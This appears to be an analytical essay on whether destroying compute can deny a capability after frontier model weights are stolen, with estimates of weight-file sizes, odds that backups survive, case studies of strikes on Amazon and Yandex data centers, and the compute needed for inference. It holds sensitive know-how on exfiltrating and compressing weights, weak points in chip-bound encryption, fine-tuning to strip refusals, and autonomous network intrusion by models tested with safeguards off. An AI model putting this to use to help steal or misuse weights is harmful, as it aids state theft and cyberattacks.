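# Whether Destroying Compute Can Deny a Capability Once Model Weights Are Stolen

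## What is stolen, what a strike destroys, and what denial means

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Governments and AI companies therefore worry that a rival state could steal the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and some writers have proposed that the victim threaten or plan strikes on the thief's data centers. A successful strike would destroy computers, but not any copy of the weights that the thief had already stored elsewhere. The dispute is over whether losing the computers would take away what the thief had gained, only slow the thief down, or simply hurt the thief.

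### Weights, compute and copying

A developer trains a model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting its weights in small steps until the outputs improve. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for the arithmetic of AI models. "Compute" usually means these chips together with the data centers that house and power them. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the developer runs the finished model to get work out of it, which is called inference. An instance is one running copy of the model, loaded on enough accelerators to hold it. A company with many customers runs many instances of the same weights file.

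Inference costs far less than training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) gave a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and an estimated inference cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At those prices, the training budget would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, but the gap between them explains why someone would steal weights. The thief skips the data, the research and the training run. RAND listed only two things the thief would still need: compute for inference, and the architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

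"Theft" is a slightly misleading word for taking model weights, because the thief makes a copy. The victim still has its model and can go on selling access to it. A court can order a stolen painting returned, but a thief who returns a disk of weights, or deletes a file in front of witnesses, could still keep another copy.

A developer can cut off an outsider who gains access to a model without taking its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's API, the interface that lets outside programs send requests to a model. They used it for several weeks to reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, because the model was still running on computers the company controlled. Nobody took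 the weights. If the contractors had taken them, they could have run the model on other computers, and Anthropic could not have shut it down.

### Weights, methods and outputs

A rival can also take other things from an AI company, and a strike on data centers would bear on each of them differently.

Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, listed methods separately from weights and chips. Methods include algorithms and the know-how that engineers carry in their heads. Lohn drew a comparison with the machines that print advanced chips using extreme ultraviolet light. Building one is hard even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience. Weights are much less like a blueprint because the file already contains the result of the hard work, although it does not reveal everything about how the developer trained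 the model. Lohn also expects know-how to become easier to steal as companies write more of it down in forms that their AI systems can read.

A rival can also imitate a model through distillation, which *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes as capturing the model's outputs and then training a different model on them. The distiller never sees the original weights. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes the legal point that distillation involves no break-in to download anything, and that the distiller gets the kind of output any legitimate customer could get. The distiller may well lie about its identity to get it.

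The distinction matters because the best-known accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation, which people often call theft. A bill before the US Congress that targets distillation is titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released in September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said the companies gained access through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

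All of that is a way of querying a model that somebody else is running. A company that already held the weights would have little reason to use a transfer station. The agencies recommended spotting suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing intelligence between companies. These remedies work only if the rival has to go through the victim to use the model, so they would not hinder a thief who has a copy of the weights.

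How much these campaigns achieved is less clear. The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Sokhansanj was more doubtful, citing figures Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese labs had with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of them, against 13 million for MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. These figures are a fair reason for doubt but don't settle the question, because they cover only one developer's models and only the traffic it caught.

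A distiller needs continued access to the victim's model, which the victim can try to cut off, and enough compute to train a model of its own. The victim of distillation therefore has remedies well short of force. A victim of weight theft no longer has those remedies, which is why destroying computers is considered at all.

Distillation also requires access to the model, which may push rivals towards stealing the weights of models they cannot reach. Lohn observed in April that Mythos was not open to general use, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Anthropic has since disclosed an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it has no plans to release.

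### Whether a theft has happened

As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the full weights of a leading lab's frontier model. Weights have leaked onto the open internet, however. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These leaks show how little a developer can do once the weights are out, but they are not evidence of secret theft by a state.

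The lack of a confirmed case offers little reassurance, because a thief would keep quiet and a victim might not know or might prefer not to say. The known defences are also poor. Security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a RAND scale, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). The third level should keep out criminals, but keeping out states requires the fourth or fifth. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that the assessors had no access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But in its own August risk report, Anthropic had put state attackers with novel chains of exploits "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that no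 frontier developer meets that bar.

A thief could also try to get in by being hired. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it expects people to keep applying for its jobs under false identities. The scenario is hypothetical, but a government could reasonably plan for it.

### Capability as a product

It is tempting to say that the thief "has the capability" once it has the file. A file on a disk does nothing. What the thief can do depends on the weights, on compute and on the skill of the people running the model, and these behave more like factors in a multiplication than items in a sum. A rough formula:

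output = q × s × (G / g)

Here q is the best quality of work one instance can do, which the weights determine. The factor s, between 0 and 1, is the share of that quality the operators draw out. G is the number of accelerators the thief has for the purpose, and g is the number one instance needs, so the number of instances is G / g, rounded down.

In an invented example, each instance needs 50 accelerators and the thief has 100,000, enough to run 2,000 instances. A strike that destroys 95% of the accelerators leaves 5,000, enough for 100 instances, each as capable as before. A hacking campaign that needs five instances can continue unaffected, but a plan to automate a research programme with 2,000 instances loses 95% of its workforce. Total capability falls to zero only if the thief has fewer than 50 accelerators left, too few to run even one instance, however good the weights are.

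The formula is crude, because good engineers can make up for some lost compute by getting more out of each chip, and many tasks do not scale neatly with the number of instances. But it shows why removing one factor can matter even when the others survive. A shortage of compute can also matter without a strike. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argued that a state such as Russia could not expect to make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since it lacks the GPUs and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price.

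### Denial and delay

Denial means preventing the thief from gaining what the theft was for. Whether a strike achieves this depends on what the thief wanted and when the thief wanted it.

- **Complete denial.** A small state under embargo keeps its only suitable computers in one data center. After the strike it cannot run a single instance and has no prospect of doing so. The file survives and is useless to it.
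- **Partial denial.** The thief in the example above keeps its hacking campaign and loses its research programme.
- **Temporary denial.** The thief can run nothing from March to September, and then new machines arrive and it can do everything it had planned.
- **Delay.** A weapons-design project that would have taken the thief two years with the stolen model takes three.

Temporary denial is a period in which the thief goes without the gain. It overlaps with delay, which is the extra time the thief needs to reach a given level of capability or output, but a project can be delayed without ever stopping. Delay can also become denial if the gain is only useful until a certain date. For example, if a state steals a model to win a war that will be over by the summer, machines that arrive in the autumn will be too late to help.

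### The argument that a strike cannot deny

The case against treating a strike as denial is short enough to set out in steps:

1. A strike destroys hardware.
2. Copies of the weights survive.
3. Enough compute survives, or the thief can find enough elsewhere, to run them.
4. The thief can replace the compute that it lost.
5. So a strike slows the thief and does not deny the capability.
6. So retaliation by strike is punishment.

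The question assumes that the strike succeeds in destroying hardware. The strongest of the substantive claims is that copies of the weights survive. A frontier model was already terabytes in size in 2024, which is large enough to make an unusual transfer out of a company noticeable, but small enough that a state could easily store a spare copy.

The claim about remaining compute is strong for small-scale uses, which need only a few instances, and much weaker for large-scale uses, which need thousands to be worthwhile. People who disagree about the claim often have different uses in mind. Destroyed chips can probably be replaced, so the main question is how long that would take. Lohn reported that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of export-controlled AI chips despite American and Chinese restrictions, which suggests that determined buyers can find sellers. But those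 companies were buying in peacetime and adding to existing stocks of chips rather than rebuilding them.

A strike that only slows the thief may still deny it the capability. That depends on how long the delay is and how long the stolen model's advantage would last, not on whether the thief eventually recovers. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to run about half a year behind the American leaders. If so, a Chinese thief gains something like a six-month head start on what its own labs would have built anyway, and a strike that delayed it by a year could erase that gain. But the same strike would also set those labs back, so the stolen model might keep its lead over anything else the thief could make.

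The final step, from "not complete and lasting denial" to "punishment", is the weakest because it assumes that nothing lies between them. On that assumption, bombing an enemy's tank factory would count as punishment whenever the enemy could rebuild it. Strategists use "punishment" to mean inflicting harm that does not depend on taking away the gain. A strike that cuts a thief from 2,000 instances to 100 takes away some of the gain, whatever else it does.

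## Copies and backups: whether the stolen file survives

Whether the stolen weights survive a strike depends on how many copies exist and, above all, on where they are. Files are easy to copy, but customers of both Amazon and Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, permanently lost data in 2026 when drones hit the companies' data centers. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, and Ukraine struck Yandex's in October.

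### The size of the file

The size of a weights file follows from a simple product:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would be a 2-terabyte file and fit on a single home-computer drive. An ordinary 10-gigabit data-center link carries 1.25 gigabytes a second and would transfer the file in about 27 minutes. A model ten times larger would take about four and a half hours and fit on one large drive or a few small ones. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) also finds that weights can be compressed well below their normal size.

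Getting the file out of the developer's network is the hard part for the thief. Once it is on the thief's own machines, nobody is watching for it, and the next copy takes less than half an hour.

Storing a model is therefore much easier than running it. The hypothetical thief in the previous section needed 50 accelerators to run one instance and 100,000 to carry out its full plans, but it needs only one drive to store the file. A government can keep that drive in a safe, an embassy or a barracks, without chips, cooling or a power supply nearby.

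### How many copies are enough

Suppose a campaign of strikes destroys each copy of the file with probability q, and that the fate of one copy has no bearing on the fate of another. The chance of losing all n copies is q multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − qⁿ

| Chance of losing each copy | 1 copy | 5 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
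| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |

Even if a campaign destroyed nine copies in ten, which would be remarkably thorough, a thief with 20 copies would still have an 88% chance of keeping at least one. With 50 copies, the chance is over 99%. If the victim could destroy 99 copies in 100, as in the bottom row, the thief would need about 460 copies to be 99% sure of keeping at least one. But it is hard to see how a victim could destroy that large a share when each copy fits on a drive that fits in a coat pocket.

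The formula's weak point is that it assumes copies are lost independently. Extra copies help only if they fail for different reasons, so fifty copies in one building effectively count as one. So do copies in different buildings that a single campaign hits together, or copies on one network that a single intruder could erase. If there is a 30% chance that one event destroys every copy, the thief's chance of keeping the file cannot exceed 70%, however many copies it has.

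A single hidden copy removes most of this difficulty. In a more general version of the formula, each copy has its own probability of loss, and the chance of losing every copy is the product of these probabilities. A strike has practically no chance of destroying a disconnected drive in a place the victim has not found, so the chance of losing every copy is also practically zero, whatever happens to the other 49. The drive might fail on its own, or someone might lose it, but a second drive in another town protects against that.

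The victim also could not confirm, before or after trying to destroy the file itself, that it had found every copy. Satellite images can show that a data center is in ruins, but not whether a copy survives on a drive somewhere else.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents storage and computing to other organisations. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones", so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that the zones are separate but within 100 kilometres of one another. Mike Chapple, an IT professor Chan interviewed, said that Amazon could lose one data centre without much trouble, but that losing several in a zone might leave too little capacity for the work.

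Amazon said that "objects" struck one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, causing sparks and fire. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, about 60 Amazon services went down in the region. Amazon later said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another had come down near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and in some places the water used to put out the fires caused further damage. Nation Thailand reported that by 3 March two of the three UAE zones were significantly impaired. The third was working normally, although some services there were affected because they relied on the damaged zones.

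Iran hit the Bahrain site again some weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April. *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reported Amazon's estimate that restoring the UAE region would take several months. Amazon stopped billing there and urged customers to move whatever they could still reach and restore the rest from remote backups.

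Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. Chan, writing in the first days, called it localized and limited. In April, after further strikes, Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) described regional and global effects. It attributed them to simultaneous damage to several sites, which standard cloud redundancy could not handle.

On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon added that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

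The Bahrain loss is the more instructive of the two. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what its regional services were designed to withstand. Copies in three Bahrain zones gave a customer protection closer to that of one independent copy than three, because the zones were close enough together for one military campaign to reach several of them. A customer with a single extra copy in Europe was better off than one whose copies were all in Bahrain.

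Hardware took the longest to recover. Six months after the first strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment and promised only an update "in the coming months". According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, Amazon gave no recovery timeline and the UAE was considering underground data centers. The buildings were still out of action long after most customers had resumed work elsewhere. Those customers could move because Amazon had spare machines in other countries, which a thief under attack may not have. But the thief would still have the file if it had stored a copy outside the area under attack.

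### Yandex

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three of Yandex's six data centers. Kyiv said it was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The first one hit, at Sasovo, shut down completely. The second, in the Kaluga region, partly shut down, and the third, near Vladimir, went completely offline, according to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026).

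Much of daily life in Russia depends on Yandex, so the effects were wide-ranging. People could not order taxis or food, check their email or pay for things. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists trouble at an airport, news sites and services that monitor the blood sugar of people with diabetes. It quotes a user of the company's payment service who had no money for food because it was all "on Yandex". Taxi and food orders also failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

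Yandex regularly ran drills in which it shut down one data center and moved the load to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. But Ukraine hit three in four days, and after the third strike Yandex's cloud platform went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst, took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity.

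Yandex nevertheless restored its services much faster than it was expected to replace the damaged equipment. By 12 October, the day after the third strike, search, maps, taxis and mail were coming back with some functions missing, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). The key functions of every service were working by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, according to *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Experts cited by the newspaper Kommersant expected the equipment replacement to take about six months.

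It is less clear whether the strikes reduced any hostile activity. Meduza reported that cybersecurity experts estimated Russian bot traffic fell to 49% of its usual level afterwards, and President Zelensky welcomed the change. Others soon disputed that the strikes had reduced bot activity.

Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data by 10 November and declared the other 2.84% unrecoverable, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The company attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and the lack of any backup on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

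Meduza estimated the 2.84% loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, enough room for 50,000 copies of the hypothetical 2-terabyte model. Even if the strikes had destroyed that many copies, a thief with one copy stored elsewhere would still have the model.

### The supercomputers that survived

Yandex also had three supercomputers for training AI models, at least two of them in the Sasovo data center. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, American-designed accelerators that Russia cannot easily replace. On 16 October the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicted that the strikes would set Russian AI back for this reason.

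Ten days later Yandex announced that it had moved all three of its supercomputers to new sites, that they were undamaged, and that they would go on training language models, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the machines work independently of one another, so Yandex can put them in different places.

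This is Yandex's own account, and the company would have little reason to publicize a loss. If it is true, the most valuable chips survived a strike that completely halted the data center. Yandex lost the use of the machines for a while, and was still setting them up at the new sites on 26 October, more than two weeks after the strike on Sasovo. That delay is modest compared with the six months that experts allowed for replacing damaged equipment.

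For an argument about stolen weights, it matters whether a strike destroyed a data center's chips or only shut the site down. A data center can stop working because it has lost power, cooling or its roof, but the accelerators may be intact and the owner may be able to carry them out. A strike removes compute for good only if it destroys the chips, and news that a site has stopped working does not establish that.

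Yandex also opened availability zones at secret locations afterwards and began applying backup rules by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. A second campaign against Yandex would probably destroy less data than the first, even if it wrecked as many buildings.

### Why cloud customers are an imperfect guide

A thief hiding a stolen model from its owner is in a different position from Amazon's and Yandex's customers, and most of the differences favour the thief.

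The thief has one small file, knows it is valuable, and can make a second copy for the price of a drive. Some businesses that rent cloud storage go without a backup in another region, but they have far more data, most of it unimportant, and would have to pay every month to back it all up.

The businesses also had little reason to plan for bombs. Yandex seems not to have planned for them either. According to Meduza, it changed its user agreement on 11 October, after the third strike, to add drone and missile attacks to the events for which it was not liable. By contrast, a state that has stolen a frontier model knows that it has given the victim a grievance. If the victim has announced that it would answer theft with strikes on data centers, the state also knows what the targets would be.

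A victim trying to destroy stolen weights might do better than these cases suggest, because neither Iran nor Ukraine seems to have been looking for a particular file. They hit buildings, and the data losses were a side effect. The victim might add spying and hacking to its strikes and pursue the copies one by one. This could work against copies on a network it had already entered, but not against a disconnected drive that nobody had mentioned in an email.

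Secrecy could also make a government worse than a bank at backing up the stolen file. If only a dozen officials know the file exists, the people who normally run backups may not be among them. Some states may make this mistake, but it would be unwise to count on it.

The recovery figures for cloud customers therefore probably understate the chance that the weights would survive. If Yandex could save 97% of an enormous and unevenly protected mass of data, a state should be able to save one file it cares about. The thief's later work is more vulnerable. Its engineers would produce adapted versions of the model, records of experiments and software for running the model on local chips. These files change every week and tend to be stored near the machines that use them, and nobody backs up all of them. A strike could plausibly destroy months of this work while leaving the original file intact.

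### A strike before the file is copied

Right after a theft, the thief may have only one complete copy of the file, on the machine that received it. If the victim destroyed that machine before the thief copied the file again, the strike would fully deny the thief the capability.

A government would have very little time to destroy a stolen file before it is copied. Suppose every machine that has the file passes it on to one other machine over a 10-gigabit link. The number of copies doubles every 27 minutes and reaches eight within an hour and a half. Anthropic needed that same hour and a half to shut the contractors out of Mythos Preview, even though it controlled the computers. To use force in time, a government would have to discover the theft, work out who was responsible, find the machine and persuade a head of state to act.

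A slow theft gives the victim more time to respond, because moving the file out may take days or weeks and the thief has only part of it until the transfer finishes. But a company or government that notices the transfer in progress can cut the connection at the source, so it would have little reason to bomb a foreign data center to stop the download.

A strike might still help in one narrow case, where the transfer has finished, the victim knows where the file went, and the thief has left it there. The thief might, for example, keep the file on a machine in another country while waiting to see whether anyone has noticed the theft. Even then, going to the machine's owner or the local police would usually be a better option than a missile strike. A strike also would not show whether the thief had already sent the file elsewhere.

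### A thief that keeps one copy

A thief has good reason to keep few copies of the file. Each extra copy makes the file more likely to survive strikes, but also gives somebody else another chance to steal it. If each copy has a 1% chance of leaking to a rival, a defector or the press, the chance that at least one leaks is about 2% with two copies, 18% with 20 and 39% with 50. An intelligence service that values its exclusive access may well decide to keep only two copies, or even one.

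A service that kept its only copy in the data center where it ran the model would lose the file along with the machines. This is an exception to the premise. The permanent loss of 2.84% of Yandex's data suggests that people do make this sort of mistake. Governments might make it too, particularly if two agencies were competing for control of the model and neither wanted the other to have it.

A thief that has kept only one copy of the weights can easily make another, and a threat to strike data centers is likely to prompt it to. A second drive in a guarded vault is enough. It adds little risk of a leak and almost removes the risk of losing the file to an air strike. A victim hoping that the thief has only one copy would therefore do better not to mention strikes, but deterrence works only if the thief hears the threat.

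A thief that did not care about exclusive access could publish the weights, and destroying data centers could then no longer eliminate every copy.

### Weights that run only on approved chips

So far, whoever has the file can run it on any suitable computer. A developer could change that by encrypting the weights and giving the decryption key only to approved chips.

In such a scheme, the manufacturer builds a secret into each chip that never leaves it, and the developer stores the weights only in encrypted form. When a data center wants to run the model, each chip sends the developer's key server a signed statement, called an attestation, of which chip it is and what software it is running. If the chip is on the approved list and running the expected software, the server sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only that chip can decrypt it. The chip then decrypts the weights inside protected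 memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read.

A thief that copied the stored file would get what looks like 2 terabytes of random numbers. It could keep 50 copies in 50 cities, and all 50 would survive the strikes but be useless. The survival formula would still be correct, but it doesn't measure whether the thief can use a surviving copy.

Binding the weights to chips also changes what a strike could achieve. Without binding, a thief who lost chips in a strike could run the file on others. Suppose instead that the weights were bound, and the thief had obtained approved chips along with the encrypted file and had got the key onto them. If a strike destroyed those chips, replacements from the market would lack the key, and the surviving file would be useless. Destroying the computers would then come close to denying the capability completely. This is probably the best case for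 a strike, but it requires the developer to have bound the weights to chips long before the theft.

Nvidia's data-center GPUs have offered this kind of protected execution, usually called confidential computing, since the H100 generation, and RAND's 2024 report recommended that developers use it to protect weights. Protecting every copy of a frontier model all the time is much harder, because the weights change constantly during training, researchers want to inspect and modify them, and a large developer runs its models on several kinds of chip in other companies' data centers. No leading developer appears to have shown publicly that its best model never exists in readable form outside protected hardware.

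The scheme also has weak points. An intruder who takes over the key server, or the software on an approved machine, may be able to get the key or the decrypted weights without breaking any encryption. Security researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from supposedly protected processors when they had physical access to them. A state with captured chips could try the same thing, with a well-equipped laboratory and no time limit. If it succeeded once, it could save an unencrypted copy of the weights, run it on any suitable hardware and put a spare in the vault.

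This scheme cannot help once a readable copy has been stolen, because the victim cannot encrypt a file on somebody else's drive or revoke a key that the thief never needed. A developer that adopts the scheme next year could protect the models it trains from then on, but a readable copy stolen this year would still run on any accelerators the thief could find.

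## Running the stolen model on the computers that remain

A thief that still has the weights after a strike needs accelerators to run them on, either its own that survived or others it finds elsewhere. One instance of a large model may need only 8 or 16 accelerators, and a large data center holds tens of thousands.

### What one instance needs

An accelerator works on numbers in its own fast memory, so operators must load all the weights there before the model can run. Because a frontier model is too big for one chip, they split the weights across several, which pass intermediate results to one another over fast links.

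GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.AI released for anyone to download in February 2026, is a useful stand-in for a stolen model because its size is public. It has 744 billion weights, which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, a widely used accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Six H200s would be just enough to hold the weights, but accelerators usually come in servers of eight, and Z.AI's instructions for running the one-byte version use eight. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 384 gigabytes for everything else.

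Most of the spare memory holds work in progress. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each new token from stored results for all the earlier ones, so it needs more memory as the task gets longer. If each token takes up 100 kilobytes, a plausible figure for an efficient model, a task of 100,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes, and the spare memory has room for 38 such tasks at once. This matters for counting AI agents, models that work through a long task step by step using tools such as a web browser or a command line, because one instance can run dozens of them at the same time.

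The last requirement is speed. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token, but all 744 billion must be in memory because the next token may use different ones. The chips have to read those 40 billion weights, or 40 gigabytes, for every token. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so eight could in theory produce 960 tokens a second for a single task. Real systems are much slower. Running many tasks together increases the total number of tokens per second, because the chips can read a weight once and use it for several tasks, but each task then takes longer.

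Separate instances of the model don't need to exchange data, so a thief can run one in a university basement and another a thousand kilometres away without slowing either. Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires thousands of chips to work in step.

### A million accelerators, less 90%

The hypothetical 2-terabyte model from the previous section would fit on 15 H200s with almost no memory to spare. In practice the thief would use 16, in two servers of eight, which leaves 256 gigabytes for processing requests. Suppose the thief is a great power with a million H200s.

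| Share destroyed | Accelerators left | Most instances it can run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 | 62,500 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 6,250 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 625 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 62 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 6 |
| 99.998% | 20 | 1 |

The thief needs only 16 accelerators to run one instance of the model. To prevent that, the victim would have to destroy more than 99.998% of the thief's accelerators, which no government could plan on doing.

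In some ways, the table overstates how many instances the thief could run. It assumes that the surviving accelerators are in working groups of 16 with power, cooling and fast links, but undamaged machines can stand idle for weeks while their owner moves them, as Yandex found. It also assumes that the state gives every surviving chip to the stolen model, though its armed forces, banks and own AI companies would all want some. Sixteen accelerators is also the bare minimum for an instance. If the operators used 50, as in the earlier example, to get more speed and more room for long tasks, the 100,000 surviving accelerators would run 2,000 instances instead of 6,250.

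In other ways the table overstates the hardware a thief would need. Storing each weight in half a byte would shrink the file to 1 terabyte and let one instance run on eight accelerators, usually with some loss of quality. The thief could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares DeepSeek's R1 model with smaller models distilled from it. One with 32 billion weights, small enough for a single accelerator, scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 34%. Epoch's author would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad range of abilities. Making the smaller model also takes some compute, so a careful thief would do it before any strike.

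The thief could run the model without accelerators. A large ordinary server with a terabyte of standard memory could hold GLM-5. If it read that memory at 500 gigabytes a second, it would produce at most 12 tokens a second for one task. That is fast enough to answer questions, but writing 100 million tokens would take three months.

### Small-scale use: breaking into a network

Hacking is the small-scale use with the best evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported a test of OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The testers had planted a weak route for models to find in the institute's earlier networks, but not in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, still broke in on every completed run without human help.

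GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The best single run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The model's work cost $168 for 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour, which is roughly the price of renting a few accelerators. OpenAI can sell it at that price because many customers share each instance. A thief with only one job to do would still need all 16 accelerators to hold the weights, but that is 0.0016% of the million the great power started with. If the stolen model worked as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra, one instance working on one break-in at a time could finish about 570 of them in a year, and more if it ran several at once.

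Real targets would be harder to break into than the test network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, so the result doesn't show whether the model could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. These are good reasons to doubt that $168 would pay for a break-in at a well-defended company. But they do little to strengthen the case for a strike, because even if a real campaign took a hundred times as much work, a handful of instances could still do it in a few weeks.

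The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't reflect what an ordinary customer could do, but they are a better guide to what a thief could do. OpenAI vets people who want broader access and monitors how they use it, but it does this on its own systems, so a thief running the weights elsewhere would face neither check. The model might still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief could weaken those refusals with further training, which takes far less compute than the original training.

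States already use AI in this way. Lohn described a Chinese attacker that linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, to attack real victims. The attacker's tools were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches. In April, Lohn still considered a large boost to China's intrusion ability more hypothetical than realised. Zero Energy is a reason to take that possibility more seriously now.

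A strike on a great power's data centers would therefore barely disrupt a hacking campaign or other work that a few instances can do, such as helping one team of engineers design a weapon. The campaign might stop for a few days while the operators moved to other machines, and they could prepare for that by keeping a second set of machines running elsewhere.

The thief may have had much of this capability without the theft, because some models that anyone can download are already competent hackers. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, they trailed the best closed models by about seven months on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the sharp jumps it had found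 more recently in closed ones. If they do, a thief who lost the stolen model would have a free substitute within months. Otherwise the stolen model is worth more, but 16 accelerators can still run it.

### Large-scale use: ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent.

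Suppose a thief had just enough computers to repeat the run, and a strike destroyed nine-tenths of them. The thief could then run 1,000 agents. If the work divided perfectly, the agents would need 880 hours, or about 37 days.

Research doesn't divide perfectly, and oddly enough that helps the thief. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and extra agents do nothing to speed those up, so losing agents does not slow them down either. If f is the share of the original 88 hours that went on such steps, then:

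time with a tenth of the agents = 88 × (f + 10 × (1 − f)) hours

When f is zero, the formula gives the 37 days. If half the original time went on steps that extra agents could not speed up, the smaller team would finish in 20 days, and if nine-tenths did, in a week. The formula could also underestimate the time, since some searches may work only when thousands of agents share what they find. But for most projects, a tenfold loss of compute should lengthen the work at most about tenfold.

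Whether 37 days matters depends on what the thief wanted. A state that wanted one proof would get it a month late, but one that planned to run projects of this size back to back would finish about 10 a year instead of about 100.

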